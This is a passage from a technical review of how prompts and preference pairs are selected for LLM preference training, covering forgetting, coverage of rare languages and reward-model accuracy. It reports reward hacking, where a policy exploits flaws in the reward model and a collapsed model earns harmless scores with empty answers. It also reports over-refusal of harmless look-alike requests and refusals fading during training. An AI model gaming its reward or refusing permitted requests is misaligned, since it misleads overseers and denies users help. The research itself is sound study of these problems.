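These results are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Both benchmarks report an average, which can rise even if the model gets worse at simple requests. If a fifth of the requests are easy and the model loses ten points on those but gains five on the rest, the average goes up by two. AlpacaEval 2.0 probably contains many easy instructions, but Guo and colleagues don't report results for them separately. The benchmarks also weren't built to test factual accuracy against an answer key, or whether the model refuses the right requests.

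### Easy prompts can be better training data

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts and reward model but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and called the prompt easy if the average reward was high. They then trained with DPO, pairing the best and worst of five sampled answers.

Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave worse results than training on equally large random samples from the other three quarters. A Llama-based model that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning got a length-corrected score of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the hard prompts and 29.5% with the easier ones. Training on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. Xiao and colleagues also tried to improve the preferred responses to the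 hard prompts by picking them from 20 samples or taking them from a much larger model, but neither method beat ordinary training on the full set.

The 38.9% is probably inflated, because 30% was the best of the shares, from 10 to 50%, compared on AlpacaEval 2.0 itself. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the PVar experiments, the results were almost the same, 34.3% with hard prompts and 34.8% with easier ones.

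The two studies are compatible because average reward measures how good the answers are, while PVar measures how much they differ. A prompt can have mostly good answers that still differ enough for the reward model to rank them, and a very hard prompt can have answers that are all equally bad. Dropping low-PVar prompts removes some very easy prompts and some very hard ones. However, Xiao and colleagues' result counts against rules that simply favour hard prompts.

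Other researchers have asked a related question about easy preference pairs, and they disagree:

- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes DPO runs on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three groups, sorted by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Pairs with a large gap trained faster, and pairs with a small gap gave weaker alignment.
- *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for the small gaps, measured by the policy's own implied reward, because these pairs produce stronger gradients.
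- Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, blame easy pairs for the loss of general ability they saw when they applied DPO to models that handle images and text. They keep those pairs but limit how far training on them can move the policy from its starting point.

Dropping easy pairs might leave every ordinary request in the data, because a pair is easy when its two answers are easy to tell apart, even if the prompt is hard. A simple request may come with two good answers that are hard to tell apart, and a difficult one may come with an answer that is obviously wrong.

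### Random sampling against active selection

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, come closer to testing the worry, because their selection rule drops prompts and they check general abilities as well as win rates. They used online DPO, in which the current policy writes responses during training and a judge labels them. The judges were all AI models: DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Skywork (a stronger one), Beaver (one trained for safety) and three sizes of GPT-5.

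Their active rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest response entropy, which passes over prompts the policy answers in nearly the same way each time. Among pairs of responses to the remaining prompts, it then picks those with the largest

|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|,

where r is the policy's implied reward. The comparison arm draws pairs at random and has the same labelling budget. Training lasted 625 steps, with three random seeds per setting and four small models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations released by Anthropic.

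Win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before DPO. The measure of general ability is the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, mostly about science and common sense. The table gives some of the results, chosen to show how widely they vary.

| Prompts and judge | Model | Win rate, random / active | Change in benchmark accuracy (points), random / active |
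|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% / 75.9% | −9.55 / +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% / 96.7% | −5.33 / −2.07 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% / 78.5% | +0.06 / +1.18 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% / 72.0% | −1.56 / −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% / 43.9% | +1.11 / −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% / 61.5% | −9.44 / −9.50 |
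| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% / 49.0% | +0.09 / +0.05 |

A model can win almost every comparison while getting worse in other ways, as the second row shows for both selection methods. In a more extreme case, Oh and colleagues tracked Gemma-2B's answers during training with the Beaver judge. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Yet the win rate was above 70%, presumably because the safety judge scored empty answers as harmless. A collapsed Llama model, when asked what naphthalene does, replied with a remark about an election. These are failures on ordinary requests, but a badly chosen judge seems to have caused them, and they also occurred with random sampling.

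In some settings, active selection avoided large losses that occurred under random sampling. With the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points on average under random sampling and gained 0.06 under active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, the changes were −12.35 and −0.39. But the fifth row of the table shows the reverse, with a loss of 9.42 points under active selection and a gain of 1.11 under random sampling.

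Each of these averages covers only three runs, and the results vary widely between runs. The Beaver result for random sampling has a standard deviation of 15.90 points, which would result if one run had lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. The active-selection collapse on UltraFeedback is also consistent with one bad run out of three. If one method collapses in one of three runs and the other in none, that is weak evidence that the other is safer.

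Random sampling had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model, and active selection had the better benchmark result in 16. The average loss exceeded five points in seven combinations under random sampling and three under active selection. Active selection did slightly better on the benchmarks overall, whereas it should have done worse if skipping low-entropy prompts were generally harmful.

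The judge mattered more than the selection rule. With the GPT-5 judges, no combination lost more than 0.1 points on average under either method, although the runs with Qwen2.5-7B also used a lower learning rate.

Active selection is also hard to justify given the time it takes. One cycle of collecting data and updating the model took 181 seconds with it and 9 seconds without, or 20.2 times as long. The extra time can be worthwhile if human labels are very expensive and selection reduces the number needed, but here selection mostly failed to raise the win rate. Oh and colleagues tested only this one selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues keep every prompt and select only the responses, and they did get better results from selection on benchmarks that included mathematics and instruction following.

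### Which preference pairs cause forgetting

Kim and colleagues asked which preference pairs cause the damage. Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair's risk using three features and trains on the pairs with the lowest scores. Their evidence comes from human preference labels in HH-RLHF.

The first feature is the reference margin,

Δp_ref = (1/|y_w|) log π_ref(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π_ref(y_l|x),

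where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, |y| is a response's length in tokens and π_ref is the model before preference training. A positive margin means that the model already found the preferred response more likely, token for token. The second feature is the difference in length between the two responses. The third is how closely the wording of the prompt and preferred response resembles a sample of general benchmark data, using TF-IDF, a standard method that represents a text by its words and gives rarer words more weight.

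To test each feature on its own, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. The table shows the points lost on five general benchmarks, followed by the alignment gain, which is the increase in how often the model assigns the higher probability to the preferred response in a held-out pair.

| Group | Reference margin, loss / gain | Length difference, loss / gain | Similarity to general data, loss / gain |
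|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Pairs with large reference margins caused the most forgetting and taught the model the least. According to Kim and colleagues, when the margin is large and negative, the model strongly favours the rejected response, and reversing that preference takes a large change to its parameters. When the margin is large and positive, they argue, the model already has the right preference, so the update changes the parameters without teaching it much.

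At the first step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, even those the model already ranks correctly, because the loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Pairs the model ranks correctly before DPO are easy in a different sense from those in the previous section, whose weight shrinks because the policy has learned them during DPO.

The table doesn't prove that margins in both directions are harmful, because the riskiest group can contain both kinds. Based on their own observations, Kim and colleagues count a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size, so the group leans towards pairs the model already ranked correctly. If anything, this suggests that leaving out some easy pairs protects general abilities.

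When one response is much longer than the other, the difference in length can account for most of the margin, which makes the gradient larger but no more informative about quality.

The similarity column is the most relevant to everyday requests. The model trained on the pairs most like the general data lost 0.85 points and the one trained on the least similar pairs lost 0.95, so there is little sign here that training on familiar-looking material protects familiar abilities.

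### Selection that learns more and forgets more

Kim and colleagues also compared BALIGN with other ways of choosing 5% of the pairs, on two models and separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three of these methods, Selective DPO, BeeS and PD, are designed only to improve alignment. In all 12 comparisons, models trained on the pairs these methods chose lost more general ability than models trained on randomly selected pairs, but also gained more alignment. When trained for helpfulness, Llama lost 5.2 points of general ability and gained 5.6 points of alignment with Selective DPO, compared with a loss of 2.1 and a gain of 3.2 with random selection.

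Most of the damage appeared on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Llama's score fell from 80.6 to 68.1 with Selective DPO, but only to 80.2 with random selection. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the score fell from 68.8 to 68.0 and 68.2 respectively, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

This is the best evidence that selecting preference data can harm an ordinary skill, but it doesn't show that missing easy prompts caused the harm. Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss, which a model learns most easily. BeeS combines estimates of the reward margin, and PD selects pairs on which several criteria agree. These methods favour clear pairs, so they are closer to keeping easy data than to dropping it. A simpler explanation is that a consistent training signal changes the model more, so it both learns and forgets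 more.

Models trained on prompts selected by BALIGN lost less general ability than those trained on randomly selected prompts in all four settings, and gained more alignment. The averages make the advantage in general ability look more secure than it is. For Llama on helpfulness, the average loss was 0.9 points with BALIGN and 2.1 with random selection, but much of that gap comes from HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems. Without HumanEval, the average losses are 0.6 and 0.8. On IFEval, random selection did better than BALIGN in three of the four settings. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's hyperparameters on held-out data, and they don't report how much the results varied across training seeds.

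### What developers have tried

The closest thing to a large-scale test of dropping easy prompts comes from ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an initial one million, but the model did not improve. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model trained on human preferences for some tasks and from programs that check answers for others.

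The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and scored the policy's higher for about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, adjusting scores within each domain so that domains with generally high scores would not be underrepresented. Keeping 20% or 50% made the overall result worse.

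On the easier of the two test sets, the 25-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 overall when trained on all six million prompts and 38.8 when trained on the selected ones. Coding rose from 51.6 to 53.3 and logical reasoning from 27.1 to 28.7. Knowledge fell from 37.0 to 36.6, language tasks from 24.7 to 24.2 and understanding of context from 40.0 to 39.7. Small losses in these areas would be expected if training on harder prompts hurt everyday abilities, but they could easily be noise. The run on selected prompts also trained on coding and mathematics first, so prompt selection may not explain either the gains or the losses.

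A separate run with the 150-billion-parameter model tested the prompt selection by itself, comparing it with a model trained on the original million prompts alone. On the harder test set, the overall score rose from 34.0 to 35.1, but instruction following fell from 36.3 to 35.9 and understanding of context from 36.8 to 36.1.

This experiment is limited evidence about the effect of discarding mastered prompts. The original million prompts stayed in training throughout, which would have protected many ordinary abilities. Also, a high score often meant that the model had exploited flaws in the reward model, so many of the discarded prompts weren't ones it had mastered.

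Developers also combine selection with balancing. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes sorting prompts into capability categories and sampling them to get a balanced mix. The developers then dropped prompts for which the best of several answers scored little above the average answer. Balancing first helps keep small categories in the pool, although the later filter can still unbalance the mix.

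Meta filtered the training data for its Llama 4 models far more aggressively. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, Meta used other Llama models to identify the examples that were easiest to predict, then removed the easiest 50%, or 95% for the largest model, Behemoth. This shows that a large developer was willing to discard most of its easy data, but it isn't a controlled test of which abilities the models lost as a result.

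### From benchmark scores to everyday requests

None of these studies compares, on everyday requests, two models that differ only in whether their training included easy everyday prompts. Xiao and colleagues vary the difficulty of the prompts but report average chat scores. Oh and colleagues measure general ability, but their rule changes which response pairs are used as well as which prompts. Kim and colleagues select response pairs rather than prompts.

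The benchmarks are also only a proxy for how well a model handles ordinary requests. Someone who asks for a polite message to a landlord needs a short, usable reply in the right tone. A model can keep all its knowledge of science and still start to pad such replies or ignore half of the request. The IFEval results show that instruction following can fall by 12 points while scores on knowledge exams barely change. IFEval is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice exam, but it mainly tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, rather than the quality of the reply.

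The evidence gives little reason to expect a large loss from skipping low-scoring prompts in a short DPO run with a judge as capable as the GPT-5 models. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, large collapses occurred under both selection methods and with all three of the other judges, including Skywork, the stronger reward model, but never with a GPT-5 judge. A loss of a point or two on easy requests may still occur. It would be about as large as the gains that supporters of selection report, and an average chat score could easily hide it.

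## Why are rare domains and languages covered so thinly?

Prompts in rare languages and specialist fields drop out of training for three reasons. The pool may contain very few of them. Selection by score may use most of the budget on one kind of hard prompt. And where a reward model gives good and bad answers similar scores, preference variance (PVar) can be low even for a prompt the policy handles badly. Adding prompts helps with the first problem and a more varied selection helps with the second, but the third needs a better reward model.

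### A small share stays small

If a language makes up 0.1% of the pool, a random draw of 1,000 prompts will contain one prompt in that language on average, and 37% of such draws will contain none. Random selection keeps the pool's proportions on average, so it also keeps any shortage the pool already has.

Coverage is thin mostly because preference data for these domains and languages is expensive to collect. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls large-scale preference data "prohibitively expensive" for low-resource Indian languages, which have little text available for training. In specialist fields such as medical assistance, each label may require expert knowledge, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). For languages, developers can machine-translate English preference pairs instead, but *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns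 that such translations are often noisy, especially in low-resource languages.

### Scores that crowd onto one kind of prompt

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this crowding when selecting comparisons for human preference labeling. They tested an older rule called BALD, which trains several small preference models on the labels collected so far and picks the comparisons on which their predictions differ most. The pool consisted of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and many posts appeared more than once. Only about 70% of the posts in each batch BALD picked were distinct. Comparisons from the same post often score high together, and BALD scores the whole batch before any new labels can change those scores. The preference model trained on BALD's picks was no better than one trained on the same number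 of randomly chosen comparisons.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, studied the problem in supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. They compared five difficulty scores:

- Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts an example. They kept the examples with the highest values.
- Confidence is the probability per token that the model gives the reference answer, averaged over training epochs. They kept the lowest values.
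- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability across epochs. They kept the highest values.
- Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much an example's gradients change during training. They kept the highest values.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) measures how much seeing the question helps a model predict the answer, compared with a model trained on the answers alone. They kept the lowest values.

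One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of the examples in three multiple-choice datasets about everyday and social reasoning. Selecting examples at random often worked as well as using the best difficulty score, and sometimes better.

To find out why, they measured coverage. They represented each example by the untuned model's last hidden state and grouped the examples into clusters. Let P(j) be the share of the full pool in cluster j, and Q(j) the share of the selected examples in it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is

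JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σⱼ P(j) log(P(j)/M(j)). It is zero when the selection has the same mix of clusters as the pool, and it reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when the two share no cluster. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many clusterings.

Random selection diverged least from the pool for every dataset, model and subset size. Across the six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so selections that resembled the pool tended to produce more accurate models.

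These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because each one combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data resembles the full pool more closely than one with 1%, and it also gives the model more to learn from, so accuracy and coverage would rise together even if coverage itself had no effect. Pandia and colleagues don't claim causation and leave that question to later work.

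### Coverage on a mixed pool

Pandia and colleagues also built a selector that uses coverage alone. It divides the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random selection. Picking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead brought no gain and did worse on small subsets.

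They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample from Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that spans many domains. The table gives scores for 5% and 25% of the data on three tests: MMLU, a general knowledge exam; BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems; and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The model was allowed ten attempts at each HumanEval problem.

| Selection method | MMLU, 5% / 25% | BBH, 5% / 25% | HumanEval, 5% / 25% |
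|---|---|---|---|
| VoG | 59.6 / 61.2 | 46.8 / 48.3 | 33.6 / 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.8 / 61.9 | 49.7 / 47.9 | 31.5 / 30.6 |
| Perplexity | 61.0 / 61.7 | 47.2 / 48.3 | 30.3 / 31.4 |
| Confidence | 61.6 / 62.1 | 49.5 / 48.0 | 27.3 / 29.5 |
| Random | 61.2 / 61.7 | 48.8 / 48.2 | 36.5 / 37.5 |
| Coverage | 62.6 / 62.6 | 48.8 / 48.4 | 31.8 / 40.2 |
| All the data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Selecting by difficulty hurt programming most. At 25% of the data, coverage selection scored 40.2, random selection 37.5, and the best of the four difficulty measures 32.3. Random selection also beat all four measures at 1%, 5% and 15%, but not at 10%.

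The case for coverage over random selection is weaker. Coverage selection's 2.7-point lead at 25% is only four or five programming problems, and at 5% random selection was ahead by 4.7 points. Coverage selection has a small, steady lead on MMLU, however.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the scores measure how well a model fits reference answers. PVar and pass rates instead measure how the model's own answers differ, so prompts selected for preference training may not cluster in the same way. Programming is also a rough stand-in for a rare specialism, since instruction datasets usually contain plenty of it. Law or medicine might be affected more or less than programming.

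### Good coverage can still leave out a language

A selection can have low divergence and still leave out rare groups, because dropping a whole language can raise the divergence less than slightly over-representing a common group. If the language with 0.1% of the pool forms its own cluster, dropping it completely and keeping everything else in proportion raises the divergence from zero to only 0.00035. Keeping the language but letting a group with half the pool grow to 53% of the selection raises it to about 0.00045.

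Taking one example from each cluster represents rare prompts slightly better, because a small cluster gets as many places as a large one. But a rare language benefits only if it forms its own cluster. Selecting 1% of 50,000 examples this way requires 500 clusters, averaging 100 examples each. A language that makes up 0.1% of the pool has 50 examples, so it may well share a cluster with other prompts and get no place at all. Only a guaranteed minimum, or quota, would rule that out.

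### When the reward model can't judge the answers

The third cause is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the policy writes five answers to a dangerous request, three safe and two harmful. The reward model puts a gap of g between every safe answer and every harmful one, and no gap within either group. Of the 20 ordered pairs of answers, 12 compare a safe one with a harmful one, so

PVar = 0.6 × (σ(g) − 0.5)².

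We can take plausible values of g from the gaps that Zhao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They translated 100 safety questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer, into several languages. The gap is the model's average log-probability per token for the safe answer minus that for the harmful one. It averaged 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali.

With those gaps, PVar is 0.065 in English and 0.00006 in Bengali, about a thousand times lower, even though the five answers are just as mixed. Under the cube-root bound of Guo and colleagues, the upper limit on the DPO gradient in Bengali is about a tenth of the limit in English. A selector that keeps high-PVar prompts would keep the English prompt and skip the Bengali one. Yet when Zhao and colleagues asked the model the questions, 55% of its answers were unsafe in Bengali, compared with 9% in English.

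The gaps in this example come from the policy's own probabilities. A separate reward model might do better, but reward models also lose accuracy outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated a standard English test to cover 23 languages. The test checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dedicated reward models and DPO-trained models used as reward models each lost more than 8 points of accuracy on average, while language models prompted to act as judges lost 3. Accuracy was much lower than average in some languages. One Qwen-based reward model ranked 75.5% of pairs correctly in Portuguese but 60.5% in Greek.

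Even Greek is far from the hardest case. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the languages in that benchmark counts as low-resource. Ghosal and colleagues tested low-resource languages, using translated safety pairs and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The last column of the table shows the results when they also gave the reward model examples of good and bad answers from related languages with more data, such as Hindi.

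| Language | Accuracy of the reward model alone | Accuracy with added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% |
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% |

In three of the four languages, the reward model alone was close to chance or below it. The same model was right on 93% of English safety pairs from a different benchmark (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*). People checked the translations into the Indian languages, but awkward wording may still explain part of the drop in accuracy.

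### Low accuracy doesn't always mean low variance

A reward model that can't judge a language might give every answer a similar score, or very different scores in the wrong order. Ghosal and colleagues show an example of the second in Bodo. For a prompt asking how to hotwire a car, the reward model scored the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. A gap of that size would give a PVar of about 0.043 in the five-answer example, not far below the 0.065 for English. A selector would probably keep this prompt, and if the same reward model supplied the labels, training would push the policy towards the unsafe answer.

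There is some evidence that the gap between the scores of good and bad answers narrows in rarer languages. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models and AI judges tend to score good answers lower and bad answers higher in languages with fewer resources. Zhou and colleagues report higher scores in lower-resource languages, which is also consistent with a narrowing gap because they scored only the worse answer from each pair.

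Zhou and colleagues also measured the spread of scores across different prompts. After they removed each language's average, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English and about 4.7, or a fifth lower, in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. If score gaps within a prompt also shrink by a fifth, a gap of 2 becomes 1.6, and PVar in the five-answer example falls by about a quarter, from 0.087 to 0.066. With a drop of that size, a language would lose some of its places under a strict cutoff but would stay in the data. None of these studies computes PVar for each language, so the thousandfold drop in the Bengali example is possible but hasn't been measured.

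Generous scoring causes a different problem for rules that use the average reward. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer in a language, the bonus cancels when PVar compares two answers, but it still raises the average, which a developer may take as a sign that the model has mastered the prompt. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A rule that drops high-scoring prompts could discard the Ukrainian one as already solved.

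Subtracting each language's average score reduces the reward model's preference for some languages over others. Zhou and colleagues set a common threshold at the median score and compared the share of answers above it in each language. Averaged over four kinds of task, subtraction cut the difference between the most and least favoured languages from 33.4 points to 11.6. ByteDance made a similar adjustment by domain when it selected its low-scoring prompts. Subtracting averages can't restore a gap that the reward model fails to detect.

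### Equal numbers of pairs, unequal gains

A rare language may benefit less than a common one from the same number of preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 100 translated safety pairs in each of seven languages. They compared this with their method, MPO, which trains the model to separate safe and harmful answers in the other languages by about as much as it already does in English. The table shows how often harmful requests from a multilingual benchmark got past the model's safeguards.

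| Language | Starting model | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

On one benchmark, DPO cut unsafe answers by more than four-fifths in Chinese but hardly changed them in Swahili. On a second benchmark, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili from 48.6% to 18.2%. MPO used the same translated pairs and did much better in Swahili on both benchmarks, which suggests that DPO's poor use of the pairs was part of the problem.

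Safety training can also work less well in other languages than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced usefulness more than it did in English, and in many of them it also added less protection. Neither study varied how prompts were selected, so they show only that rare languages are harder to train well and that a fair share of the data may not be enough.

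### The case for choosing by uncertainty

Selection doesn't have to work against rare prompts if the score measures the reward model's uncertainty. Das and colleagues' proof that random sampling can miss an unusual prompt shows why.

It describes each pair of answers by a vector z and models the reward gap as z · θ, where θ must be estimated from the labels. All but one of the N prompts have z = (1, 0), and the remaining prompt has z = (−½, √3/2). The true θ is α(½, √3/2) for a positive constant α, so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt.

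If all the labels come from ordinary prompts, they carry no information about the second coordinate of θ. When they all favour the first answer, the best fit within the allowed length is θ = (α, 0). This ranks every ordinary pair correctly but gives the odd pair a gap of −α/2, which ranks its answers in the wrong order. Das and colleagues choose α so that labelling errors are rare, and show that labelling T randomly chosen prompts out of N leads to this result with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 500 labels and 10,000 prompts, that is at least 90%.

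Their algorithm selects prompts by uncertainty, so it would label the odd prompt by the second round. One label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about the first coordinate but not the second, which makes the odd prompt the most uncertain in the pool.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about the worst prompt or the average one. Das and colleagues measure the largest error on any prompt. If errors are averaged over the pool instead, a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 barely changes the result, and random sampling looks fine. Zhao and Jun criticise the worst-case measure because it ignores how difficult the particular problem is. However, it is more useful to someone worried about a neglected language, because an average can hide large errors in that language.

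Zhao and Jun's method prioritizes pairs whose predicted gap is small compared with its uncertainty, because their order is still in doubt. In this respect it is close to the opposite of PVar. A Bengali pair with a predicted gap of 0.04 would rank near the bottom by PVar and near the top by their rule. But some close pairs really are ties, and labelling them teaches the reward model very little.

BAL-PM, the method that Melo and colleagues designed to fix BALD's repetition, looks for unfamiliar prompts directly. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

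U(x, y₁, y₂) + β · H(X ∪ {x}).

U is the disagreement among the preference models, as in BALD. H is the entropy of the labelled prompts, X, after the new prompt x is added, and it measures how widely they are spread in the language model's representation space. β sets the balance between U and H. A prompt far from anything already labelled raises H the most, so the rule tends to select prompts from sparse regions of the pool. Updating H after each pick also keeps the batch from filling with near-copies.

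With BAL-PM, the preference model needed 33% fewer human labels than with random sampling to predict human choices equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it had not trained on. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, and the posts and articles were in English, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would help with a rare language.

BAL-PM's sparse-region term might help cover rare languages, because unfamiliar languages look unusual to a model. Zhou and colleagues found that the base model behind one reward model gave the same answers a total negative log-probability 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English. But the term depends on good representations, and a model that barely knows a language may not place its prompts sensibly in the representation space. Melo and colleagues also warn that BAL-PM might favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered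 across that space.

Uncertainty can only help choose what to label, and the labels themselves must come from another source. The BAL-PM experiments used human judgements, which a bilingual annotator could also provide for Santali. If the labels came instead from a reward model that ranks only 44% of Santali pairs correctly, choosing more Santali prompts would add more wrong labels than right ones.

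## What happens to refusals when safety prompts are selected by signal?

When developers select safety prompts by how much signal they offer, the model can go wrong in two ways. It may start complying with harmful requests, because the selector drops those requests once the model refuses them reliably. Or it may start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the selector scored those as easy and dropped them too. The experiments below show that refusals can fade during unrelated training and can spread to harmless requests, but none compares two models that differ only in whether a selector chose their safety prompts. One developer has also described in detail what happened to a large model whose safety prompts it selected this way.

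### A harmful request is informative only while the model is undecided

A small calculation shows how quickly the preference variance (PVar) of a prompt like Guo and colleagues' hacking request can fall. Suppose the model refuses such a request with probability q and otherwise complies, and the reward model scores every refusal g higher than every compliant answer. Two independently sampled answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so

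PVar = 2q(1 − q) × (σ(g) − 0.5)².

With a gap of 2, PVar is 0.073 when the model refuses half the time and 0.003 when it refuses 99% or 1% of the time.

Harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, are usually easy at first because a model with little safety training answers nearly all of them. It may begin to refuse them only as it learns to refuse harmful requests. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 prompts of each kind. It assumes that the mixed-outcome filter samples eight answers per prompt and that every prompt in a set has the same pass rate.

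| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Harmful prompts kept | Look-alikes answered | Look-alikes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 983 | 97% | 216 |
| Late | 98% | 149 | 85% | 728 |

If the developer filters once, at the early checkpoint, the model trains on 4.5 harmful prompts for every look-alike throughout the run. If it starts refusing the 784 look-alikes that the filter removed, training on them can't correct it, because they are no longer in the data. A filter that resamples the whole pool would bring many of them back by the late checkpoint, when it would keep almost five look-alikes for every harmful prompt. By then the model has already got worse at them, and the new mix pushes it towards complying.

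Refusals of harmless requests rise from 3% to 15% between the two checkpoints. A developer who tracks only one safety score could easily miss this, because correct handling averaged over both sets rises from 78.5% to 91.5%.

### Refusal can fade during training on other tasks

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much refusal a model loses when its later training is unrelated to safety. They made several copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters. They trained one copy on another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and a second on the same amount of safety text, which described harmful situations and included unsafe draft replies with critiques and revisions.

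Both copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. Finally, the researchers trained both copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, using a program to check the answers. The copies learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% accuracy), but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the safety-text copy.

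They repeated the comparison with a second arithmetic task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and with DPO on UltraFeedback's AI labels. The table shows the fall in refusal in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Web-text copy | Safety-text copy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO, reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 |
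| DPO, UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety-text copy also kept more of its refusals when the researchers replaced UltraFeedback with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

The GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. In standard GRPO, that penalty applies to answers to the training prompts, so it would directly limit changes in how the model does arithmetic but not in how it responds to harmful requests.

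These experiments show that refusals can fade when no safety prompts remain in training. They don't show that keeping the prompts would have prevented the loss, because no copy of the model was trained on arithmetic and safety prompts together. As an earlier section explained, GRPO would also get no training signal from a harmful prompt until the model failed to refuse it at least once.

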